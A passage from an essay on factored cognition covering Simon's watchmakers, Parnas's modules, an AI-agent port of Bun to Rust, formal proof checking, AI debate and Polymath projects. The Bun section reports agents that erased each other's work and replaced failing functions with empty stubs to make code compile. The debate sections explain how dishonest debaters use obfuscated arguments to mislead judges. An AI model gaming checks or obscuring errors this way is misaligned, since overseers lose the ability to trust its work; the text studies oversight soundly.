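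In the talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller accepted computations this large as long as they were correct, because nobody would carry them out. A learned model would imitate their results with a tiny fraction of the work. The model has to replace whole branches of the tree, because doing 90 percent of the steps would still leave people with more than 100 trillion. Developers also have to train it without an astronomical amount of data, a problem Stuhlmüller set aside in the talk. He thought this would take much better machine learning than existed in 2018, and that even then it would almost certainly not work for some subjects.

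Ought had already tried a small part of the job, predicting people's considered judgments and recognizing when a prediction was unreliable. By July 2018 it had put this work on hold, after the project had taken about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time and produced relatively little scientific gain. Language models have since become much better at imitating short human answers, so this failure is weak evidence about what is possible now.

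The difficulty that came up with ciphers is more lasting. A tree that can run any program can run searches that have no shortcut, and a model that uses little compute can't imitate those. Anyone who relies on such a model has to give up the claim to cover every computation, which made the argument attractive, and show for each kind of question that the tree's answers follow a pattern a model can learn.

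A reader of the talk raised a different objection, that if a tree has a quadrillion steps, developers have to train on its finished answers, which don't show the reasoning behind them. Splitting thought into small steps was supposed to avoid this. The reader asked why developers shouldn't instead use the answers of a few experts who think in the normal way. This is hard to rebut for questions that experts can answer. The reader accepted that splitting makes sense when a task is too hard for any person, which is the case Christiano's scheme is meant for.

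### The comparison with symbolic AI

Stuhlmüller told his audience that any resemblance to "Good Old-Fashioned AI" was no accident. The name refers to symbolic AI, the early programs that reasoned with explicit symbols by following rules people had written. The program Searle had in mind, by Roger Schank's group at Yale, used a script of what happens in restaurants to answer questions about stories. If a man in a story is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, a program like this can answer that he didn't eat it, even though that isn't stated in the story. But somebody first had to write the restaurant script, and stories about other situations would need other scripts.

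Stuhlmüller said factored cognition was essentially an attempt to succeed where symbolic AI had failed. He saw its main advantage as the ability to run exponentially large computations. This is an advantage only if symbolic AI failed for lack of computing power. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1965 onward that symbolic AI had a different problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that human understanding rests on intuition and on a background that nobody has put into words, and that formal rules can't capture it. If he was right, a faster computer would not have given Schank's program any understanding of funerals.

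Dreyfus's objection is easier to answer for a tree of people, because the workers bring their background understanding with them. Any of them can say what happened to the hamburger without a script. But Stuhlmüller also thought that a tree meant to go far beyond human ability probably can't use most of what its workers know about particular subjects. Their feel for English, for example, doesn't help with a language that nobody speaks. Relying on the workers' own understanding limits how far the tree can get, but without it they are back to writing explicit rules. They would have far more computing power than Schank had, but no better idea of what the rules should be.

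## What makes one question separable from another

A good subproblem has an answer that the worker who delegated it can understand and use without repeating the work or knowing how another worker reached it. It is also much shorter to state than to solve, since otherwise she might as well solve it herself. "What is 300 × 5019?" meets both conditions. "What should I know about contract law before I read this lease?" is short enough, but a useful answer might fill a book.

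Harth asked how solving a subproblem differs from thinking about the whole problem for an hour. The difference is hard to define, because anything a person learns in that hour solves some problem. He proposed looking at the length of the solution, by which he meant everything about the subproblem that matters for the whole. A chess player who studies a position for an hour makes many observations about many moves and probably can't summarize them. If she spends the hour finding out how good one bishop move is, the whole result may be that the move is terrible.

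A short answer can leave out too much, though. Suppose the bishop move is terrible only because it leaves a rook undefended. A player who discovered this herself would wonder whether she could defend the rook first and move the bishop later, but a player who is told only that the move is terrible would stop considering it. How long an answer needs to be depends on what the asker will do next, which the worker writing it usually doesn't know.

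Harth thinks ordinary learning has the same aim. Someone who knows how to shop for groceries thinks of it as a certain amount of time and a full fridge, and doesn't think about the hundreds of movements in between. He concludes that factored cognition mostly requires people to do what they already want to do when they learn a subject. But by his own account, a familiar task feels easy because you already know which details to ignore and when to return to them, and a worker who is new to the subject doesn't know that yet.

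### The two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) illustrates the advantage of building from finished parts with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. Their watches have 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. He completes 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 assemblies per watch, but when he is interrupted he loses only the one he is working on.

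Let p be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker adds a part, and let Sₖ be the average number of attempts at adding a part before k parts hold together. He first needs k − 1 parts and then tries to add one more. Because a failure sends him back to the beginning, he goes through all this 1/(1 − p) times on average:

Sₖ = (Sₖ₋₁ + 1)/(1 − p), with S₀ = 0, and therefore Sₖ = [(1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1]/p.

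If p is 1 percent, Tempus needs 100 × (0.99⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1), or about 2,316,000 steps. Hora needs 111 × 10.57, or about 1,174. Hora is therefore nearly 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's own figure was about 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion of* Simon's paper, gives the lower number and explains Simon's mistake. Simon counted five parts' worth of work for each of Hora's attempts, which is what Hora loses when the phone rings. But nine in ten attempts succeed, and each of those takes ten parts' worth of work. Hora's advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If it rings once in a thousand parts instead of once in a hundred, he is only about 1.5 times as fast.

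Each worker in the tree must stop after 15 minutes, so finished intermediate answers are extremely valuable when they exist. The watchmaker parable isn't evidence that they exist, because Hora designed his watches to be built from groups of ten parts. Saltzer warns that the right hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of others that look equally plausible.

Workers on separate subproblems also need a way to tell whether an answer is right without knowing the rest of the solution, as Simon's other example shows. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly has to try, on average, half of the 10²⁰ possibilities. If the lock is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all. "What is the right setting for dial 3?" is a short question with a short answer on either safe, but he can answer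 it without knowing the other nine settings only if the dials click.

### Strong links within parts, weak links between them

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the elements within each part affect each other strongly and the parts affect each other only weakly. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles in each room are about equally warm, though the rooms still differ. After a few days the whole building has nearly the same temperature.

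Someone predicting the temperature of one room over the next hour can ignore the other rooms. Over several days the other rooms matter, but one thermometer reading from each is enough. If each room has 20 cubicles, she needs one number from each neighboring room instead of 20. That number is the short answer Harth was looking for, and it works because it summarizes the room with almost no loss.

Simon conceded that only a tiny fraction of conceivable systems have this property, but he thought that many systems in nature and society do. In one of his examples, the price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices of a few others, but household consumption is an exception because it has strong links to most industries. Design problems often have a similar exception, because what the customer wants can affect every component.

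His evidence is also about systems, and a single question can involve many parts of a system that divides neatly. The organs of the body are fairly distinct, but "Why is this patient always tired?" may involve most of them. Several goals can also depend on the same part. If a house has to be warm, quiet and cheap, three workers who take one goal each will all redesign the same walls, so even a complete list of goals can be a poor way to divide the work.

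Working on one goal at a time can still help a single researcher. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant invented logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. He first found systems that each had one of the properties he wanted, then systems that combined several. The final method has no parts that correspond to those properties. The earlier systems gave him a sense of how to get each property, which is much harder to pass on to someone else than a number or a lemma.

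Sometimes people can make questions separable themselves. Every computer on the internet needs a unique name. In Saltzer's example, a central office gives one person control of all names ending in "edu." That person gives MIT control of those ending in "mit.edu," and so on down to somebody who wants to call a machine "ginger." He only has to check the names in his own group, because names in other groups have different endings.

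### One program, split two ways

An interface is what people working on one part need to know about another part. Harth illustrates its value with a program of 900,000 lines. If an amateur can write 50 lines an hour, 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week should finish in six weeks. He guesses that it would really take at least 20 times as long, because every line becomes harder to write as the program around it grows. But if three teams each write a third, and each can treat the rest as two simple interfaces, each team's work is only slightly harder than writing a program of 300,000 lines.

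Whether the interfaces are simple depends on where the task is divided. David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) divides one small program in two ways. The program makes an index by repeatedly moving the first word of a line to the end, then listing all the versions alphabetically. From "red sports car," for example, it also makes "sports car red" and "car red sports."

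Parnas thought most programmers would split the program roughly by the order of the work, with separate modules for reading the lines, rotating them, sorting them and printing the result. With this split, every module depends on how the computer stores the lines, so programmers have to change all of them if the text turns out to be too long to keep in memory. They also have to agree on the storage formats before they can work separately.

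In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a decision that someone may later want to change. Only one module contains the details of storage, and the others call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word in line 12. Its programmer can therefore change the storage without telling anybody. Parnas called this information hiding. If programmers aren't careful, the program runs more slowly because the modules constantly call each other. But he pointed out that the two splits could produce identical finished programs and differ only in how people had divided the work.

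A problem that looks inseparable may only have been split badly, which is good news for the hypothesis. But most people don't think of the better split first, and finding it requires a good idea of which decisions are likely to change. Even Parnas found a mistake in his version after using it in a class project. He had specified that the rotation module would provide the lines in a fixed order, which no other module needed and which ruled out some simpler programs.

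### Leaky abstractions

Even a good interface can hide something that matters. An abstraction leaks when people who rely on it have to deal with the details it was supposed to hide. *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) gives the example of TCP, the internet protocol that is supposed to guarantee that messages arrive. Programmers can normally ignore the network underneath, but if the cable is severed, messages can't get through, and if the network is overloaded, they arrive very slowly.

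Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who has worked on many engineering teams, thinks that all abstractions leak and that this is a serious problem for factored cognition. He accepts that ten people can design a better device than any one of them could alone, but in his experience they have to explain things to each other constantly, until their understandings of the task largely overlap. He expects the project would collapse if 100 people each spent a tenth of the time. He often studied laser specifications, sketched algorithms and worked out what users needed, though he wasn't the best person for any of these jobs. He did so because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which was hard to see unless one person knew about both.

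An example with invented prices shows how this can happen. A company wants to build a cheap laser device for measuring distances, and it can choose between two lasers and two programs. One program corrects for noise but needs a more expensive processor.

| Laser | Program | Total cost | Accurate enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy, $100 | Simple, $20 processor | $120 | No |
| Noisy, $100 | Noise-correcting, $70 processor | $170 | Yes |
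| Steady, $400 | Simple, $20 processor | $420 | Yes |
| Steady, $400 | Noise-correcting, $70 processor | $470 | Yes |

If one worker looks for the cheapest laser and another for the cheapest processor, both answer correctly, but the resulting device doesn't work. Asking instead for the cheapest laser that is accurate enough with the simple program also gets a correct answer, but the device then costs $420. The best design costs $170, and workers can't find it by asking only about lasers.

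### What it costs to deal with interactions

Defenders of factored cognition can answer that workers can revise the first split. When the $400 quote comes back, the worker above can ask whether a better program would allow a cheaper laser. If every worker in a three-level tree asks all her subquestions three times, the bottom level becomes 3³ = 27 times as large, which isn't much by the standards of these trees. It is harder to ensure that somebody suspects the program matters. In Byrnes's image, the expert who might have said so has already given his report and left the meeting.

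Workers can also send richer answers. One could list every laser with its price and noise, and another could list how much noise each program tolerates. A third would then find the $170 design in a minute. This works because the laser and the program affect each other only through noise. If they also shared limits on power, heat and weight, a worker who had to quote a price for every combination of the four, at ten levels each, would have to list 10,000 prices.

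Finally, workers in the tree can ask about interactions directly, with questions like "How could the choice of program affect the choice of laser?" There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n parts, so ten parts require 45 questions and a thousand require 499,500. With one worker per pair, the latter would take about half of the million-worker tree. Some problems appear only when three parts are combined, and a thousand parts form about 166 million triples. Workers checking a pair also need to see the details that matter, which a summary may have left out.

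Knowing which parts barely affect each other lets a tree skip most of these questions, so the replies work best on problems that are already nearly decomposable. They are least convincing for another of Byrnes's examples, in which a team fixed a problem with a chip by realizing that the users' requirements weren't quite what the team had thought. No list of pairs of components would have included that. His evidence is personal experience with teams whose members could talk whenever they liked and had no reason to try anything stricter. Still, it describes a common kind of design work, and anyone who expects small tasks to replace it needs to explain how the workers would notice such misunderstandings.

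### The Bun port

A software project in May 2026 shows how much work can be done through small tasks when the interfaces between parts already exist. Bun is a popular tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. He ran about 50 workflows, loops in which some agents wrote or fixed code and others reviewed it, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. After 11 days the new version passed the entire test suite. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

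Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is not a neutral source. Some outside evidence suggests that the result is usable. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

The translation of Bun resembles factored cognition in some ways. The 1,448 files averaged about 370 lines, agents translated many of them in parallel, and reviewers saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning. But the old program supplied most of the interfaces. It was already divided into files, and each file specified what its replacement had to do. The tests, with more than a million individual checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions and could check the new one piece by piece. No agent had to decide what Bun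 should do or how to tell whether the translation worked.

The work was much less separate where the old code didn't supply an interface. Rust needs explicit rules about how long each piece of data stays in use, which Zig leaves to the programmer, and the right rule can depend on code in many files. Before the main translation, agents traced how long data stayed in use throughout the program and put the results in a table for the other agents. Sumner also spent about three hours with Claude on a translation guide that all the agents followed. He wanted to split the program, which Zig had treated as a single unit, into about 100 packages. Many pieces depended on each other in circles, and fixing this revealed about 16,000 compiler errors.

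Early on, several agents shared one copy of the code and ran commands that set aside or erased each other's unfinished work. Later, when told to get the packages to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones, which satisfied the instruction but defeated its purpose. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching for such problems, which he corrected by changing the instructions.

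The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one case, the translated code contained a temporary number and a note that a later phase would supply the real one. No later phase did, so the limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, too low for some real projects. Each agent could do its own task and still leave the temporary number in place.

The agents also started from a design that already worked. Sumner had spent a year writing the first version of Bun himself.

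## Checking arguments one step at a time

The agents that translated Bun could work separately partly because they could test whether a piece was right. Formal proofs allow even more separation, because a person can check one line without knowing what the rest of the proof is about, or even what that line means. This makes formal proof the best case for the hypothesis, at least for the version in which workers check answers that others have found.

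A formal proof is a list of statements. Each one is either an axiom, which people accept without proof, or follows from earlier statements by one of a fixed set of rules. The rules refer only to the arrangement of the symbols. Take the claim that 2 + 2 = 4, and write S for "the number after," so that 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Two rules define addition:

- Rule A: x + 0 = x
- Rule B: x + Sy = S(x + y)

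The proof then takes four lines:

1. SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0), by rule B.
2. SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0), by rule B.
3. SS0 + 0 = SS0, by rule A.
4. SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0, by putting line 3 into line 2 and the result into line 1.

Four people can check one line each. The person with line 2 takes rule B, replaces x with SS0 and y with 0, and checks whether the symbols match. She doesn't need to know that they stand for numbers. The person with line 4 needs to see the first three lines, but not the reasons for them. If all four approve, the claim follows from the rules. A proof with a million lines needs only a million checks like these.

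### Proofs that computers have checked

People rarely check formal proofs by hand, because the work is long and dull and a careless checker can miss an error. Instead, they use a proof assistant, a program that checks every line and often fills in routine ones. The part of the program that applies the rules can be small enough for experts to inspect, so they don't have to trust the rest.

One of the best-known examples is the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations. After several years, the referees were 99 percent certain that it was right but couldn't vouch for all of it. Hales then started a project called Flyspeck to turn it into a formal proof, which he and more than 20 others finished in August 2014.

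In December 2020 Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked for help checking a theorem of his own whose proof he didn't fully trust. Volunteers began checking it in Lean, a proof assistant. About half a year later they had confirmed the part that worried him most, and they finished the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in July 2022.

AI systems have since made such checks much faster. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that one of its internal systems had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The announcement came with a written proof and a version in Lean. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work, to formalize the 166-page paper. OpenAI did it in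 17 hours. Cook's figure depends on a guess that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but even if his figure is ten times too high, people would have needed more than 13,000 hours.

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on October 6, 2026, introduced a much larger release from the same system, with 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 42 percent of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without Lean proofs might contain errors.

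OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released the day before. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A line-by-line check should catch this kind of mistake.

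Independent checking has been slower. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the findings. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without a Lean proof, which made up more than half of the total.

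For a later result, OpenAI arranged outside review from the start, and experts still had work to do even though the proof was machine-checked. In late October it claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain problems take to solve. Three experts, two of whom had helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, agreed to coordinate the review, Inc. Russia reported. At their request, OpenAI immediately published the written argument and a Lean version.

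### What the computer doesn't check

A proof assistant can confirm that a statement follows from the rules, but someone still has to judge whether the statement expresses what people meant. Suppose a programmer defines a prime as a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides, forgetting to exclude 1 and the number itself as divisors. Since 1 divides everything, no number fits his definition, and the proof assistant will accept a proof, correct at every step, that every prime is larger than a million.

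A person can catch this mistake by reading only the final statement and the definitions behind it, which are usually far shorter than the proof. But she has to know what a prime is supposed to be, and understanding the concepts in research mathematics that well can take years of training. Line-by-line checking therefore still requires context, but only for judging the statement and its definitions.

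OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had a related problem. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the written paper with the Lean version and finds that they don't match. In Lemma 8.6, the paper claims a stronger estimate than the one in the Lean code. The successful check of the Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper is right. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, doubts that the problem is fatal. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, he thinks the Lean code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI replied that its models might have come up with two different proofs.

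If Hansen is right, mathematicians can believe the theorem but can't rely on the paper to learn why it is true. They already had trouble reading some of the 722 manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who tried to read the paper solving one of his favorite problems. The colleague said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone straight into the bin. Whether people can understand a proof matters less for the hypothesis about checking, which is only about whether workers can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it matters a lot to anyone who hoped that small, readable steps would add up to an argument people understand.

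### A dispute over one step

Most published proofs aren't formal. Mathematicians leave out steps they expect a trained reader to fill in, and a proof counts as correct once enough specialists agree that it is. Specialists could not agree on a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, which concerns the prime factors of whole numbers a, b and c for which a + b = c. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers, totaling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the conjecture with a theory he had built largely on his own. Years later, few other mathematicians said they could follow it.

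In March 2018 Scholze and another German mathematician, Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that it failed at one place, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, and that no small change could repair it. Mochizuki replied that the gap came from their simplification of his theory, which treated different objects as the same. A journal from his own institute published the papers in 2021, but that didn't settle the dispute.

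Readers narrowed a disagreement over more than 500 pages to a single corollary, much as the two debaters in Harth's model narrow theirs to one statement. But a stranger could not judge that corollary in 15 minutes, because whether it is safe to treat two objects as the same depends on the theory in the earlier pages, which the two sides understand differently. A formal proof would remove the doubt about the step, but somebody would first have to spell it out in enough detail for a computer, and that requires the understanding that is in dispute.

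Arguments outside mathematics are harder to check one step at a time. For example, there are no agreed rules for getting from three studies and an expert's opinion to the conclusion that a drug is safe. A worker who sees only that step has to use her judgment, and another worker may judge it differently.

Ought (2020) tried this kind of checking on 49 arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. Someone who had read a review made a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with quotations, and another reader added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step, and a claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. With the most detailed arguments and the best settings, the judges passed 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, its own staff wrote the claims, and at other settings four in ten of the claims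 that passed were false. In one typical failure, quotations about "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support the false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The characters were older, which was clear from the full review but not from any short quotation.

### Arguments that are wrong somewhere

It would take people too long to check every step of a very long informal argument. Debate is meant to avoid this by having an opponent lead the judge to the mistake. In an argument with 1,024 steps, the opponent can say which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has one step left to check. This works only if the opponent knows where the error is.

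*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems between people, with other people as judges. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could say which step failed. They called these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. The dishonest debater says it has none, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If she reliably could, she could also factor the number, and RSA encryption is secure only if nobody can do that.

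Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this trick to fool a judge. The honest debater can explain that the quick test is easy to verify and that finding factors is hard, so it means little that nobody has found any. Barnes and Christiano worried more about their physics arguments, which looked like the arguments an honest person would make. To make one, a debater chooses a plausible subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. If the answer is wrong, at least one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which, and she can defend both the same way.

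In an idealized version in formal logic, each round doubles the number of claims and exactly one is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024. Imagine what a judge would see:

- If she checks 50 claims at random, she has about a 5 percent chance of finding the false one.
- The honest debater can only tell her that each claim has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being false.
- If the argument were correct and the critic dishonest, the critic could tell her the same thing, and the claims she checked would again look fine.

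It doesn't help much to ask how reliable the steps are. If each of 1,024 steps independently has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong, the probability that they are all right is

(1023/1024)¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.37.

So the argument is more likely to be wrong than right, even though every step is 99.9 percent certain. To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, the judge would need each step to have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of error. Hardly anyone can tell whether a claim about a melting iceberg is 99.9 or 99.99 percent certain. Barnes and Christiano found that the honest physics arguments often required judges to be at least 99 percent confident in a single step, and thought even that was probably unreasonable.

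A reader suggested making the debaters first write out their whole arguments in language the judge understands. This works if the arguments are short enough. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument can be short in terms an AI system can judge and still be impossibly long in terms a person can judge. Another reader proposed a separate debate about whether an argument looks suspicious. An expert may well find it suspicious because she has solved many similar problems and knows that this approach usually gets messy, but that kind of reason is hard to defend to someone without her experience.

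None of this refutes the claim that every justified answer has a tree whose steps people could check. But Barnes and Christiano had also hoped that debaters could explore a small part of a tree far too large to read, and so give people a reason to trust all of it. They came to think that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for them to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few. They saw this as a possible limit on Christiano's amplification scheme too, where a tree can contain questions that the model doesn't know how to answer. People can't always tell such a tree from a good one without unpacking all of it.

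### Making the other side find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach a step that a person can judge. The prover gains points for being right about the direction of an error, and gains more when the error is bigger.

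Suppose the prover uses the argument with 1,024 steps and one hidden mistake. The estimator says that exactly one half contains the mistake and gives each half a 50 percent chance. The prover picks one half, and the estimator gives each half of that a 25 percent chance. After ten rounds they reach a single step, which the estimator gives a 1 in 1,024 chance of being wrong. A person checks the step and almost certainly finds no mistake. The estimator was off by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing. Throughout, the estimator can maintain that the argument as a whole is wrong.

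Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover from winning on average, using not much more computing power than the prover. To show that an honest prover can win, they need two assumptions. The prover must be able to answer every question in its own tree correctly, and the tree must be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those would have to be worthless before the majority disappeared, so that split has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

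A long chain in which every step is essential does badly by this measure. When a conclusion needs both halves of an argument, ρ is 2. The theorem guarantees an honest prover a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a tree with d levels, which for ten levels is 1/2,048. The estimator must be very precise to distinguish such a small score from zero, and the bound on its work grows with the square of that precision, here by a factor of about four million. Checking all 1,024 steps would take less work. Using fewer levels with more subclaims in each doesn't help, because with q subclaims the bound also contains a factor of q × 2³𐞥, which is 128 for two subclaims and more than ten billion for ten. These are upper limits and the actual work may be less, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues promise savings only for very stable trees.

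If an honest prover has no stable way to split its argument, the protocol rejects the argument even though it is correct. This is safer than accepting a wrong argument, but it doesn't resolve the concern of Barnes and Christiano, who believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are either small or robust. Formal proofs aren't robust either, as the wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscripts showed, but a computer can check every line. The case for a new drug or a change in monetary policy needs another source of reliability, such as several independent lines of evidence. The new protocol could help where such evidence exists, but it can't distinguish a good argument from an obfuscated one when everything depends on one delicate chain of reasoning.

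The original proof of the main theorem also contained an error. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others), and the theorem didn't hold under that definition. Three researchers who have since joined as co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

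## Finding proofs together: evidence from collaborative mathematics

Mathematicians usually look for proofs alone or in groups of two or three, and they may think about one problem for years. Since 2009, some have tried working in public, in much larger groups, through short contributions. Their discussions are still online, so anyone can see who did what, which is rare for hard thinking.

### Many people on one problem

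In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. He hoped that many people could solve a research problem together if each contributed small ideas. He was asking about problems that don't naturally split into subtasks. *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, by the writer Michael Nielsen, quotes the passage in which Gowers set aside problems that obviously suit huge collaborations, such as searching for large primes on thousands of idle computers.

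So his experiment, Polymath1, didn't test factored cognition, and in one respect it was the opposite. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that the guidelines favored a rapid exchange of informal ideas over parallel work on subtasks. They also discouraged people from working alone at length without reporting to the blog, as *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) notes. Each contribution was small, but everyone could read all the others.

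The goal was a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about a kind of tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. The theorem is roughly that if you fill a fixed share of the squares, say 1 percent, you must complete a line once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it was difficult and used tools from a distant field. Gowers wanted one that used only combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging.

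The first replies came from a mathematician in British Columbia, a high school teacher in Arizona, and Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the best-known living mathematicians. After six weeks Gowers declared the problem solved, though writing up the proof took closer to six months. More than two dozen people had by then written 800 substantive comments totaling 170,000 words, according to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA, 2009). Nielsen counted 23 people who made the notable contributions listed on the project's timeline.

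Reading 170,000 words at 250 words a minute takes more than 11 hours without stopping to think, so a worker with 15 minutes would get through about 2 percent. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reports that Gowers and Nielsen described the blogs and the project's wiki as a collective short-term working memory, which workers in Ought's scheme don't have.

In *Update on the polymath project*, Nielsen hoped that outsiders could join late without following the entire discussion. He compared the project with a chess game in which a large online team chose its moves together. A newcomer to that game only had to look at the current position and a public tree of analysis that the player Irina Krush maintained. A half-finished proof has no equivalent of the current position unless somebody who has followed the discussion writes a summary.

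Polymath's organizers also ran short versions of the experiment with problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. In one of these, 27 people solved a problem in 74 minutes with 174 comments. The group was fast, but it spent up to 33 person-hours on a problem that a gifted contestant could solve alone in the 90 minutes or so that the contest allows per problem.

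### Who contributed how much

Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, analyzed every post in five Polymath projects that led to published papers.

| Project | Contributors | Posts | Share of contributors who wrote 80% of the posts | Group with more innovative posts than expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | 118 | 1,867 | 10% | Most active |
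| Polymath4 | 63 | 545 | 20% | Most active |
| Polymath5 | 107 | 2,586 | 10% | Occasional |
| Polymath8 | 199 | 3,363 | 10% | Most active |
| Polymath15 | 57 | 1,021 | 10% | Second most active |

In Polymath1, about 12 people wrote some 1,500 posts, or around 125 each, while the other 106 averaged three or four. The most active contributors also replied to each other more often than chance would predict. This looks like an ordinary research group plus many occasional contributors. Emmanuel Kowalski, a mathematician who took part in Polymath8, likewise thought it felt close to a standard collaboration, except that anybody could join at any time.

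The Polymath5 result is more encouraging for Gowers's hope, because occasional contributors did unusually well there. But Gargiulo and colleagues counted a post as innovative if its mathematical terms differed from those in earlier posts and then appeared in later ones. They took most of these terms from the titles of Wikipedia pages. This method can detect a change of subject, but it doesn't measure whether an idea was good, and it misses new ideas expressed in terms already used. Occasional contributors may also have read the discussion for weeks without posting.

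They also found that the number of posts per day grew faster than the number of people posting. With their exponent of 1.46, twice as many people wrote about 2.75 times as many posts. This doesn't show that extra people made the others more productive, since people also turn up when something exciting is happening.

All five projects produced a paper, but most of the 16 Polymath projects counted by Gargiulo and colleagues did not. Some attracted as much enthusiasm at the start as Polymath1 but stalled when their early ideas ran into obstacles.

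### A production line for prime gaps

Polymath8 came much closer to dividing up a problem. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang released a proof that infinitely many pairs of neighboring primes are at most 70 million apart, the first such proof for any finite distance. (The twin prime conjecture says the distance can be 2.) Zhang had not tried to find the smallest possible number, and within weeks people were lowering it in blog comments. Tao and others turned this work into a Polymath project.

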